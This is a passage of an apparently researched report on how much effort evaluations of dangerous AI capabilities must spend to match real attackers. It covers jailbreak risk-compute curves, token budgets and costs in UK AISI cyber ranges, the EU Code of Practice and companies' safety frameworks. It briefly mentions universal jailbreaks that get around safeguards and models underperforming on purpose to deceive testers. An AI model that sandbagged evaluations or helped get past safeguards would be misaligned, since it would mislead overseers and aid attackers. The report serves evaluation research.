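*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) defines such curves for the related problem of how much computing it takes to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The approach comes from computer security, where experts judge a system by its "work factor", the effort it takes to break it. A success rate after ten attempts leaves out this effort, because it counts a model that complies on the first attempt the same as one that complies on the tenth.

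The Princeton researchers' risk-compute curve plots the share of trials that succeed within a given number of attempts against the average computing used per trial up to that point. They measure computing in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs, and include the computing used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges the answers. Evaluators of dangerous abilities could draw the same kind of curve by counting completed tasks instead of answered requests.

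Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. The first, C@τ, is the average amount of computing at which the success rate first reaches τ, for example 50%. If the success rate never gets that high within the test, C@τ is infinite. The second, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computing. They define it as the area under the curve divided by the total computing. That formula gives the average height of the curve, but they report results in risk per operation, so the definition and the reported figures don't quite match.

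C@τ can also be lower than the budget an attacker needs. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and has a 5% chance of success. An attacker needs 14 attempts to have at least a 50% chance of succeeding, and so must be ready to spend $14. But a trial stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, so the average cost is about $10.25. An evaluator who wants to match an attacker's budget should use the $14 figure.

A curve can show differences that a test at one budget would miss. In one comparison, a model with extra safety training was easier to break than the original when the attacker used little computing, but harder to break when the attacker used more. In another, a model with 0.5 billion parameters complied with 99% of requests within ten attempts and one with 7 billion complied with 94%, but the larger model took nearly three times as much computing to reach 50%. Part of that difference arises because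 a larger model takes more computing to run, not because it is better at refusing.

These curves cover very small budgets because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten attempts. The highest finite C@50% in their main results is 521 trillion operations, which an H100 running at full speed could do in about a second. They note that an operation count is only a proxy for an attacker's effort and leaves out practical constraints such as memory and delays.

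For larger budgets, evaluators can extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define Budget@τ as the predicted number of attempts per request at which an attacker will have succeeded with a share τ of the requests. They also study requests that a model should refuse, and they assume that attempts at the same request are independent but that each request has its own chance of success. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, the share U of requests that still resist falls in a regular way as attempts increase from n to N:

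U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

Budget@τ ≈ n × (U(n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

The exponent α depends on how many of the requests have a very low chance of success. For example, if 40% of requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, reducing that share to 10% takes 100 × 4², or 1,600 attempts. A smaller α means slower progress and a larger budget. This follows from Feng and colleagues' formulas, although they state the reverse in one passage.

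The predictions were fairly accurate. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true one, had an average error of 12 percentage points, because it assumes that a request will never succeed if its first 100 attempts fail. In three cases, they also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts a 95% success rate would take. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

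The same formulas, applied to the plain repetitions in the Princeton study, give an α of about 0.34 and predict that the agent would solve 95% of the test tasks after roughly 530 attempts. That would cost less than $600 at Princeton's prices, which an amateur could afford. This is only an illustration, since it extrapolates fiftyfold from ten attempts and assumes that the agent can eventually solve every task. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the share it solves will level off below 100%, and more spending won't raise it past that level. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of their model for this case, but a dozen runs per task are too few to tell an impossible task from one the agent has a 1% chance of solving on each attempt.

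A curve over compute also leaves out the attacker's skill, data and time. Evaluators could partly address this by publishing separate curves for different kinds of attacker, such as one who can only write prompts and one who can also fine-tune the model. Budgets can also be set in other units, such as the tokens UK AISI uses in its cyber tests.

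## Token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

In its 2026 cyber tests, UK AISI let models use between 2.5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On two leading commercial models, an attempt that used all 100 million cost about $85. An amateur could afford that, so limiting tokens is a poor way to represent attackers with little money.

### Turning threat actors into test settings

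UK AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to work out what a model could do for different kinds of malicious actor. It says these actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and access to computing for methods such as running several agents together.

UK AISI does not assign budgets to these differences, but they suggest at least two settings. In a low-effort setting, evaluators would give the model a plain prompt and standard tools and make one or two attempts. This would approximate an attacker who can use an off-the-shelf product but cannot build software around a model. In a high-effort setting, specialists would write the prompts and tools, study the model's failures, and allow many long attempts. This would approximate an organised criminal group or a state team.

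Evaluators often use computing alone to separate well-resourced actors from those with fewer resources. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at UK AISI, treat scores at large token budgets as evidence about well-resourced actors and scores at small budgets as evidence about misuse by those with fewer resources. The distinction holds only if the large budgets cost more than the poorer actors can pay.

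### The tasks and the simulated networks

UK AISI runs two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation, with four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert" (ten or more years of experience). Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack.

The range with the most published results is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to explore it, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment.

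The agents have standard hacking tools and a simple scaffold. A long attempt produces more text than a model can hold at once, so the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary that the model writes. The token limit covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning.

### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which compares token budgets. For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, no model succeeded until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models did.

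The choice of budget also changes estimates of how long a task models can handle. UK AISI measures this with a time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because UK AISI estimated in May that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

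Longer tasks need more tokens. Across UK AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, agents used thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Individual tasks varied considerably around this trend. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator may mistake an unfinished attempt for a lack of ability.

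On The Last Ones, no model had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have reported no completions for any model. With up to 100 million tokens and ten attempts per model, the results were quite different:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
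| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | — | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported the results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, both Anthropic models. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for the newer version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six completions on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

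In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished in six or seven of ten attempts. As of November 25, 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no newer study of token budgets.

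Even 100 million tokens may be too few. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit and expected further gains beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues later checked five models, including the newer Mythos Preview, for signs that their progress had levelled off. They measured growth at the limit as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y is the average score, in percentage points, at a given budget. They count a curve as levelling off if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By this standard, three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped at a low score, and Mythos Preview at a high one. On the narrow tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

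Evaluators must also decide how to divide a budget among attempts. One attempt of 100 million tokens costs about the same as ten attempts of 10 million, but on The Last Ones the ten short attempts would all have failed. In the Princeton experiment, where the tasks were much shorter, starting again helped far more than continuing. McFadyen and colleagues found that length also mattered outside hacking. On a difficult set of software repairs, ten separate attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

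### The price of an attempt

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, based on advertised prices. That is $0.85 per million tokens, well below the limit of about $5 implied by RAND's 2024 figure. The table applies this rate to smaller budgets, assuming that cost is proportional to tokens, that every attempt uses its full token budget, and that the attacker pays for nothing else.

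| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2 | $21 | $213 |
| 10 million | $8.50 | $85 | $850 |
| 50 million | $43 | $425 | $4,250 |
| 100 million | $85 | $850 | $8,500 |

Under RAND's limits, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for ten attempts of the largest size, an individual professional with $10,000 for a hundred, and a crime syndicate with $1 million for more than 11,000. The rate is approximate. In UK AISI's March tests, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

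Opus 4.6 never completed the range, however, and the models that did may cost more. Suppose Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 cost five times as much per token. One attempt would then cost $425, ten $4,250 and a hundred $42,500. The amateur could afford only two attempts and the professional 23, but a hundred attempts would still use less than 5% of the syndicate's money.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $425 an attempt, a model that completes the range three times in ten costs about $1,400 per success, and one that completes it six times in ten costs about $700. At Anthropic's 2023 rate of about $1,000 for eight hours of expert work, the 20 hours this attack takes a person would cost $2,500. Even at the higher assumed price, the model would be cheaper than the expert.

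Cost per success usually falls at first as the token limit rises, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a test budget where cost per success is lowest, but a determined attacker may have reason to use a higher limit. If a $40 attempt succeeds 20% of the time and an $85 attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the $40 attempt costs less per success ($200 against about $283). An evaluator who chose the $40 budget would report a 20% success rate, but an attacker with one valuable target and only one try at it would pay $85 for the 30% chance.

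Open-weight models can be much cheaper. UK AISI estimates that the same 100-million-token run costs $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. Its researchers used other providers, so the real costs may differ. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K3 is more worrying because it completed the range once in ten attempts. If it cost as much to run as Opus 4.6, ten attempts would cost $850, which an amateur could afford. At a success rate of one in ten, those attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one completion, though a single success is weak evidence for that rate.

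### Why evaluators test with less

Unlike an attacker, who needs only one success against one target, an evaluator needs reliable scores on many tasks. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, the narrow suite had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached that limit, the suite would cost about $15,000 per model at $0.85 per million tokens. Ten full attempts at The Last Ones would add $850. Together, they would cost less than 2% of a crime syndicate's $1 million budget.

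A government institute or a large developer can easily pay that, so testing with a much smaller budget is a choice. UK AISI explains that it keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons because the limit makes new models comparable with old ones, and because without it recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated from its existing tasks. These are good reasons when the aim is to track progress. But an attempt under that limit costs about $2, so a failure is very weak evidence about what a criminal group could do. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, and always solved the sixth once UK AISI removed the limit.

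An amateur could also afford more than the limit of 100 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a software test run by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. At the Opus rate, a billion tokens would cost $850. If token use grows with task length as UK AISI estimates, some attacks that would take an expert a week would therefore cost a professional criminal only a few thousand dollars in computing.

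Matching a syndicate's entire $1 million budget on each of 71 tasks would cost $71 million per model, which few evaluators could justify. They can instead raise the budget until scores level off, or extrapolate from cheaper runs. UK AISI is working on both. It wants to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while fast release schedules leave less time to run them. UK AISI has published a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public tests, including mathematics and writing, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. This approach is harder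 to use for dangerous abilities because the evaluator may be looking for a single rare success, so the tool requests more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### What the attacker needs besides tokens

The $85 doesn't include the work of the professionals who built the scaffold, wrote the instructions and gave the agent network access in UK AISI's tests. A novice might struggle to do this work, although in RAND's retest a ready-made coding agent needed little guidance. An expert could get better results than the test by watching the agent and correcting it when it got stuck. A low-effort setting for hacking should therefore restrict skill more than tokens. The evaluator would use an ordinary commercial agent and a novice's instructions, but let the agent run for as long as $1,000 allows.

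Custom tools could also raise an attacker's success rate. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound. UK AISI had noted in October 2024 that others may release new agent frameworks after an evaluation, which can bring out abilities the evaluators did not see.

The number of tokens an attacker needs also depends on how well they know the target. The network in The Last Ones has a built-in route to the database, and the agent starts with access to the network. A real intruder has to get in first, and may then use millions of tokens looking for a route that doesn't exist. An insider, or a state that has studied the target for months, would waste far fewer.

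The range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described an approach that included defensive tools, but the published ranges still lacked them in July 2026. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND thinks tests now need live defenders, which would make them much more complex and expensive and make the results depend on the defenders' skill. With defenders present, the risk of discovery may limit repeated attempts more than their price does, and longer attempts give an agent more chances to set off an alarm.

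An attacker who uses a closed model must also get past the developer's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models alongside Kimi K3 with these safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. The table of prices does not include the cost of getting around the safeguards or replacing accounts that the developer closes. That cost may be modest for a skilled group, since in February 2026 UK AISI's researchers described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests) even against the best-defended systems.

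An attacker using an open-weight model can avoid account checks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the joint test. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, UK AISI's researchers tried again a few times. In July, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

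## The EU Code of Practice and company policies on matching attackers

UK AISI, METR and OpenAI chose their own elicitation budgets for the tests described so far. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can now sign a code of practice that includes a duty to match attackers' elicitation resources. Several leading developers have signed it, but their own published policies differ widely in whether they promise anything similar.

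### The duty in the EU Code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers elicitation in an appendix on model evaluations. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must limit the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, such as by underperforming on purpose. Their elicitation must also match what misuse actors could realistically do and how the model is expected to be used. For example, if customers will run the model as an agent with a browser and a command line, testers must provide both.

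Evaluators can use the best known methods and still make too little effort. For example, an evaluator could build an excellent scaffold but stop after five attempts at a task, while a criminal with the same scaffold makes a hundred and succeeds. The duty to match misuse actors addresses this gap because it covers effort as well as methods.

The Code requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation even when a threat model concerns only unsophisticated people, a case where Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough. The Code's stricter rule makes most sense for open-weight models, because a novice can download a version that a skilled team has already improved.

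The duty to match expected use helps with harm that a model causes by acting on its own, where there is no attacker to match. The Code sets a minimum for testing, since a developer cannot test a bare model and then release it as an agent with powerful tools. But the developer may add better tools later, so this minimum does not replace an upper bound on what the model could do.

The Code does not specify a budget for any misuse actor. One developer might assume a hacker with $1,000 and another a crime syndicate with $1 million, and both could claim to have matched a realistic attacker. Matching the syndicate's full budget on every task would cost more than most evaluators could justify, so developers have a strong incentive to choose a poorer attacker or to estimate what a rich one could achieve.

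### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The Code is a voluntary document prepared by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test their models.

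The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and will focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the obligations in that chapter. It must still comply with the Act, but has to show this in another way.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.AI, the Chinese developers of many of the open-weight models discussed so far. The duty to match attackers therefore applies least directly to open-weight models, which attackers can modify more freely than closed ones.

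The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement begins a year later for models that were already on the market, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

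The Commission's power to request information could matter most for elicitation. A developer can leave its assumed attacker and its budget out of its public policy, but the Commission can now ask for both. The Commission could also use its access to a model to check whether more elicitation would raise the scores, though it would need skilled evaluators and a budget of its own. Recalling an open-weight model would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

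The Commission will continue to monitor and evaluate the Code and may adapt it, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. A future version could name standard attackers with stated budgets, as RAND did for theft, which would make it much easier to compare different developers' tests.

### California's reliance on company promises

California's SB 53, a 2025 law separate from the vetoed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

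Signatories to the EU Code have to meet a standard that others wrote, while this part of California's law requires a company to keep the promises it chose to make. Under the California law, a precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. For example, a company that promises to spend $1 million on simulating a crime syndicate breaks that promise if it spends $500,000, but it could defend almost any amount if it had promised only "appropriate" elicitation.

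SaferAI, which assessed these frameworks, accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but sees this exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. Signatories of the EU Code give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, while California requires developers to publish theirs. People outside government may therefore learn more from California's requirement about the attacker a developer assumes, but only if the developer has chosen to describe one.

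### How twelve companies scored

SaferAI graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after making safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies include smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. One of the 65 criteria is whether a company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match potential threat actors. To score highly, a company has to explain why its methods would reveal at least as much capability as those actors could elicit with their resources, and it should give details such as how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

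The table shows each company's scores on this criterion and on two related ones, which cover how often the company repeats its tests and how it allows for improvements that people make to a model after testing. The last column shows whether the company appears on the Commission's list for the safety chapter.

| Company | Matching attackers | Frequency of tests | Later improvements | Signed EU safety chapter |
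|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | No |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | No |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | No |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% | No |
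| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Companies score better on matching attackers than on most other criteria, with a median of about 38%, compared with 18% for the frameworks as a whole. But going from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise a company's overall score by only 1.5 percentage points, so readers can learn very little from the overall ranking about whether a company tries to match attackers.

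Anthropic's 75% score is also out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which required elicitation to reflect realistic attackers. Anthropic removed that commitment, one of the three strongest in the table, in February 2026.

Three of the companies that signed the safety chapter scored 25% or less, but they may still be complying with the Code. The chapter may not apply to all of their models, and a company can describe its elicitation to the AI Office in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 alongside its main policy. SaferAI graded only the main policy because it was more comprehensive.

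### What the companies promise

SaferAI gave OpenAI the highest score, 90%, because OpenAI explains in more detail than the other companies why its elicitation should be enough to match threat actors. But the score does not mean that OpenAI has committed to a budget. The attacker with at least $1 million for computing comes from OpenAI's research paper on gpt-oss, which does not commit OpenAI to spending any particular amount on its next model.

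Microsoft links its elicitation most directly to attackers' resources, writing that the resources it applies should be "extrapolated out" to those available to the relevant actors. This could mean that Microsoft will use as many resources as the actor would, or that it will use fewer and estimate the effect of the rest. Which approach it takes can affect whether a model appears to cross a threshold.

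Suppose evaluators want to know what an attacker with $1 million could achieve. A model scores 20% on their tests when they spend $100, 30% at $1,000 and 40% at $10,000. If each further tenfold increase also adds 10 points, the model would score 60% at $1 million. If the threshold is 50%, evaluators who reported only their best result would conclude that the model was below it, whereas extrapolating would lead them to conclude that it was above, after spending about 1% of the attacker's budget.

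Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If each measured score could be off by 5 points, the true scores might have risen from 15% to 45%, which would lead to 75% at $1 million, or from 25% to 35%, which would lead to 45%. The estimate of 60% therefore has a range of 45% to 75%, which includes the threshold. Spending the full $1 million instead of extrapolating would leave an error of about 5 points.

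Evaluators who extrapolate can still be cautious by using the top of the range. In the example, they would treat the model as if it scored 75%, 15 points above the central estimate. That would come much closer to SaferAI's criterion of an upper bound on what attackers could bring out. However, the range still depends on the trend continuing, and it would not cover an attacker who found a better method or had private data.

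Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of what its models can do, and doesn't refer to attackers' resources. If it found those bounds, it wouldn't need to estimate an attacker's budget, because no attacker could do better. But it doesn't explain how it would find them or how it would know that it had. SaferAI gave it 25% for these reasons and because Amazon shows no sign of having considered that its efforts should match those of threat actors.

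One of Amazon's criteria for releasing a dangerous model is whether the safeguards prevent malicious actors from reliably eliciting the dangerous capability. Its security teams are building ways to track advanced threat actors and how they try to get around the protections on AI models. Amazon could use the same information to set an elicitation budget, but this isn't part of its framework.

G42 says it uses methods such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating a model. It may also test a model in the language it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi, which is a simple way to match expected use. SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, gave it 50% because the framework does not link these methods to what particular threat actors could do.

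G42 can also skip in-depth elicitation in two cases. The first is when preliminary tests rule out a dangerous ability. The second is when its model scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold. G42 then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This presumption saves money, but it relies on the other company's elicitation having been good enough. It also assumes that public benchmarks track dangerous abilities, which may not be true of a model with specialised training in biology or hacking.

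### Describing an attacker without matching one

Some companies, most clearly Magic, describe the threat in detail but never connect it to their tests. Magic's policy specifies a cyber attacker's education, time and budget, yet SaferAI gave it 0%, the score for a framework that does not mention a criterion's subject. An evaluator could easily turn Magic's description into a test budget, but Magic has not promised to do so.

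xAI also scored 0%, although it has published one of the most detailed threat models for biological and chemical weapons. It divides the route to an attack into four points where a company could intervene (planning, circumvention, materials and methods), and it names the outside organisations that helped, including SecureBio and RAND. In terms of the matching argument, xAI has studied the harm and how an attacker would cause it, but has not said how much effort its testers should make in response.

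Meta describes harms in more detail than most companies. In one of its scenarios, AI carries out every step of an attack on a company network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. Evaluators can use a scenario like this to decide what to test, and it is much more demanding than UK AISI's range without active defenders. But the elicitation budget also depends on who the attacker is and how much the target is worth to them.

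Google DeepMind describes attackers mainly when it decides how well to protect its model weights. It expects that well-resourced state actors might be interested in stealing models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but for these models it recommends the lowest level of security that it assigns to any threshold. It reasons that defenders could use AI too, that society could adapt, and that stronger security would slow innovation.

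That may be a reasonable security decision, but if a state might steal the weights, the people testing the model for hacking ability should assume an attacker with a state's resources and full access to the model. A test based on a criminal with an ordinary account would leave out an attacker that Google DeepMind itself has identified. Companies could avoid this mismatch by using the same list of attackers for security and elicitation.

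Cohere rejects the approach. It concentrates on risks that it can measure or observe today, and argues that research on AI and biological weapons has not examined all the steps an attacker needs or systematically compared models with the internet. The laboratory trial with novices partly supports this criticism. But a company that does not test for an ability cannot learn when the evidence about its own models has changed. SaferAI also objects that Cohere does not explain what would change its position.

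### Keeping a match up to date

Companies have to repeat their tests to keep up with attackers. OpenAI has the highest score for matching attackers but scored 0% on how often it repeats its tests. Google DeepMind replaced its fixed schedule with a promise of "regular" evaluations. Naver has a clear timetable based on both time and model performance, but it doesn't commit to matching an attacker in those tests.

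No company scored above 50% for how it allows for later improvements. SaferAI wants companies to state a safety margin and to justify its size by forecasting progress from past improvements. It also wants the margin to reflect the type of model, because reasoning models can often do better by using more inference compute. UK AISI's token experiments support this, since they suggest that a margin based on older models would be too small.

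Companies also need to notice when attackers change. In a related criterion, SaferAI rates whether companies monitor risks outside their own models, such as better scaffolding or more frequent use of AI in successful cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 0%. Google DeepMind has the highest score in SaferAI's table, at 50%, but SaferAI's written summary describes Meta as the only company that monitors such risks.

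SaferAI groups the three criteria in the table above with two on outside checks. Under its weights, Anthropic's old policy scored 64% on all five, Microsoft's about 50% and OpenAI's 36%. A company that copied the best existing policy on each criterion would score about 71%. Most of what SaferAI asks for in this area is therefore already in some company's policy, but no company has adopted all of it.

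### What outsiders can check

A framework shows what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does. SaferAI did not grade system cards, the reports that companies publish about individual models, because they may describe something a company did only once. This makes the comparison fairer to small developers, which publish less, but it can miss good work, since a company might simulate a well-funded attacker for every model without promising to.

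A company can also do less than it promised. xAI said it would share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The grades also reflect only whether a framework describes a process, so a poorly designed process can still earn a high score. They involve judgement too, since one researcher gave the initial score for each of these criteria and two others reviewed it. The gap between OpenAI's 90% and Microsoft's 75% therefore matters much less than the gap between either of them and the five companies with nothing.

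Other assessors use different evidence and reach different rankings. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, based on 33 indicators that cover much more than the frameworks. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead overall but gives the two companies the same score on matching attackers.

Outside experts could settle some of these questions by checking the tests, but companies commit to little outside checking in their frameworks. No company scored above 25% on having independent experts review its testing methods, and the highest score for having outsiders repeat or audit the tests was 50%. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic's later arrangement with METR goes further than its old policy.

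## Whether evaluators can match a state programme

The matching argument requires evaluators to spend at least as much as the attacker they have in mind. Evaluators may be unable to match a state, since RAND's limits allow up to $1 billion and 1,000 people for a single top-priority operation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests for misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but doubt that evaluators can outdo a state.

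### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

In a misuse test, evaluators try to get a model to do dangerous work. If they fail, they infer that attackers would fail too. This inference holds only if the evaluators would have found anything that the attackers could find. A good team can be fairly confident of that when the attackers are amateurs, who lack resources and expertise, but less confident when they are states, which have plenty of both.

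Evaluators also can't tell how far behind a state they are. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state's best abilities are classified and that public information supports only limited guesses about them. Evaluators therefore cannot check their estimate of the state's budget, b_A, so they cannot show that b_E ≥ b_A, however much they spend. A government institute might know what its own country's agencies can do but would still have to guess about a rival's.

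Evaluators could also outspend a state on their own test and still miss the danger, if they test the wrong task. They usually test a model on a proxy task, a simpler and safer stand-in for the real one. In their earlier paper on the assumptions behind evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if nobody can do the real task without also being able to do the proxy. Evaluators must therefore understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do, but a state's specialists may know a route that avoids the proxy altogether.

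### Test results as lower bounds

If a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that their own attempts failed. Every test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell how far the true ability lies above it.

Their main example dates from 2024. In the original results from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than that section can hold. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt at each and 100% with several.

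Evaluators today would be less likely to make that mistake, because they routinely give hacking agents tools and let them work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart also predicted, with considerable uncertainty, that later models might need less scaffolding because developers would train them to work as agents. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss fits that prediction, since further training barely improved the model's hacking. But larger token budgets still raised scores considerably in UK AISI's tests, so evaluators can miss a lot of a model's capability even with good scaffolding.

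A model can also learn from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model which narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills this way. A state could supply classified manuals or unpublished research without changing the model. Evaluators who don't have those documents cannot measure how much the material would help.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the lower bound mathematically. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never overstate a model's level. Let y_t be the model's true level of danger and ŷ the highest level that the tests detect. The tests have a sensitivity r(u) at each level u, which is the rate at which they detect danger of that level. The probability that they detect nothing above level y is

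P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

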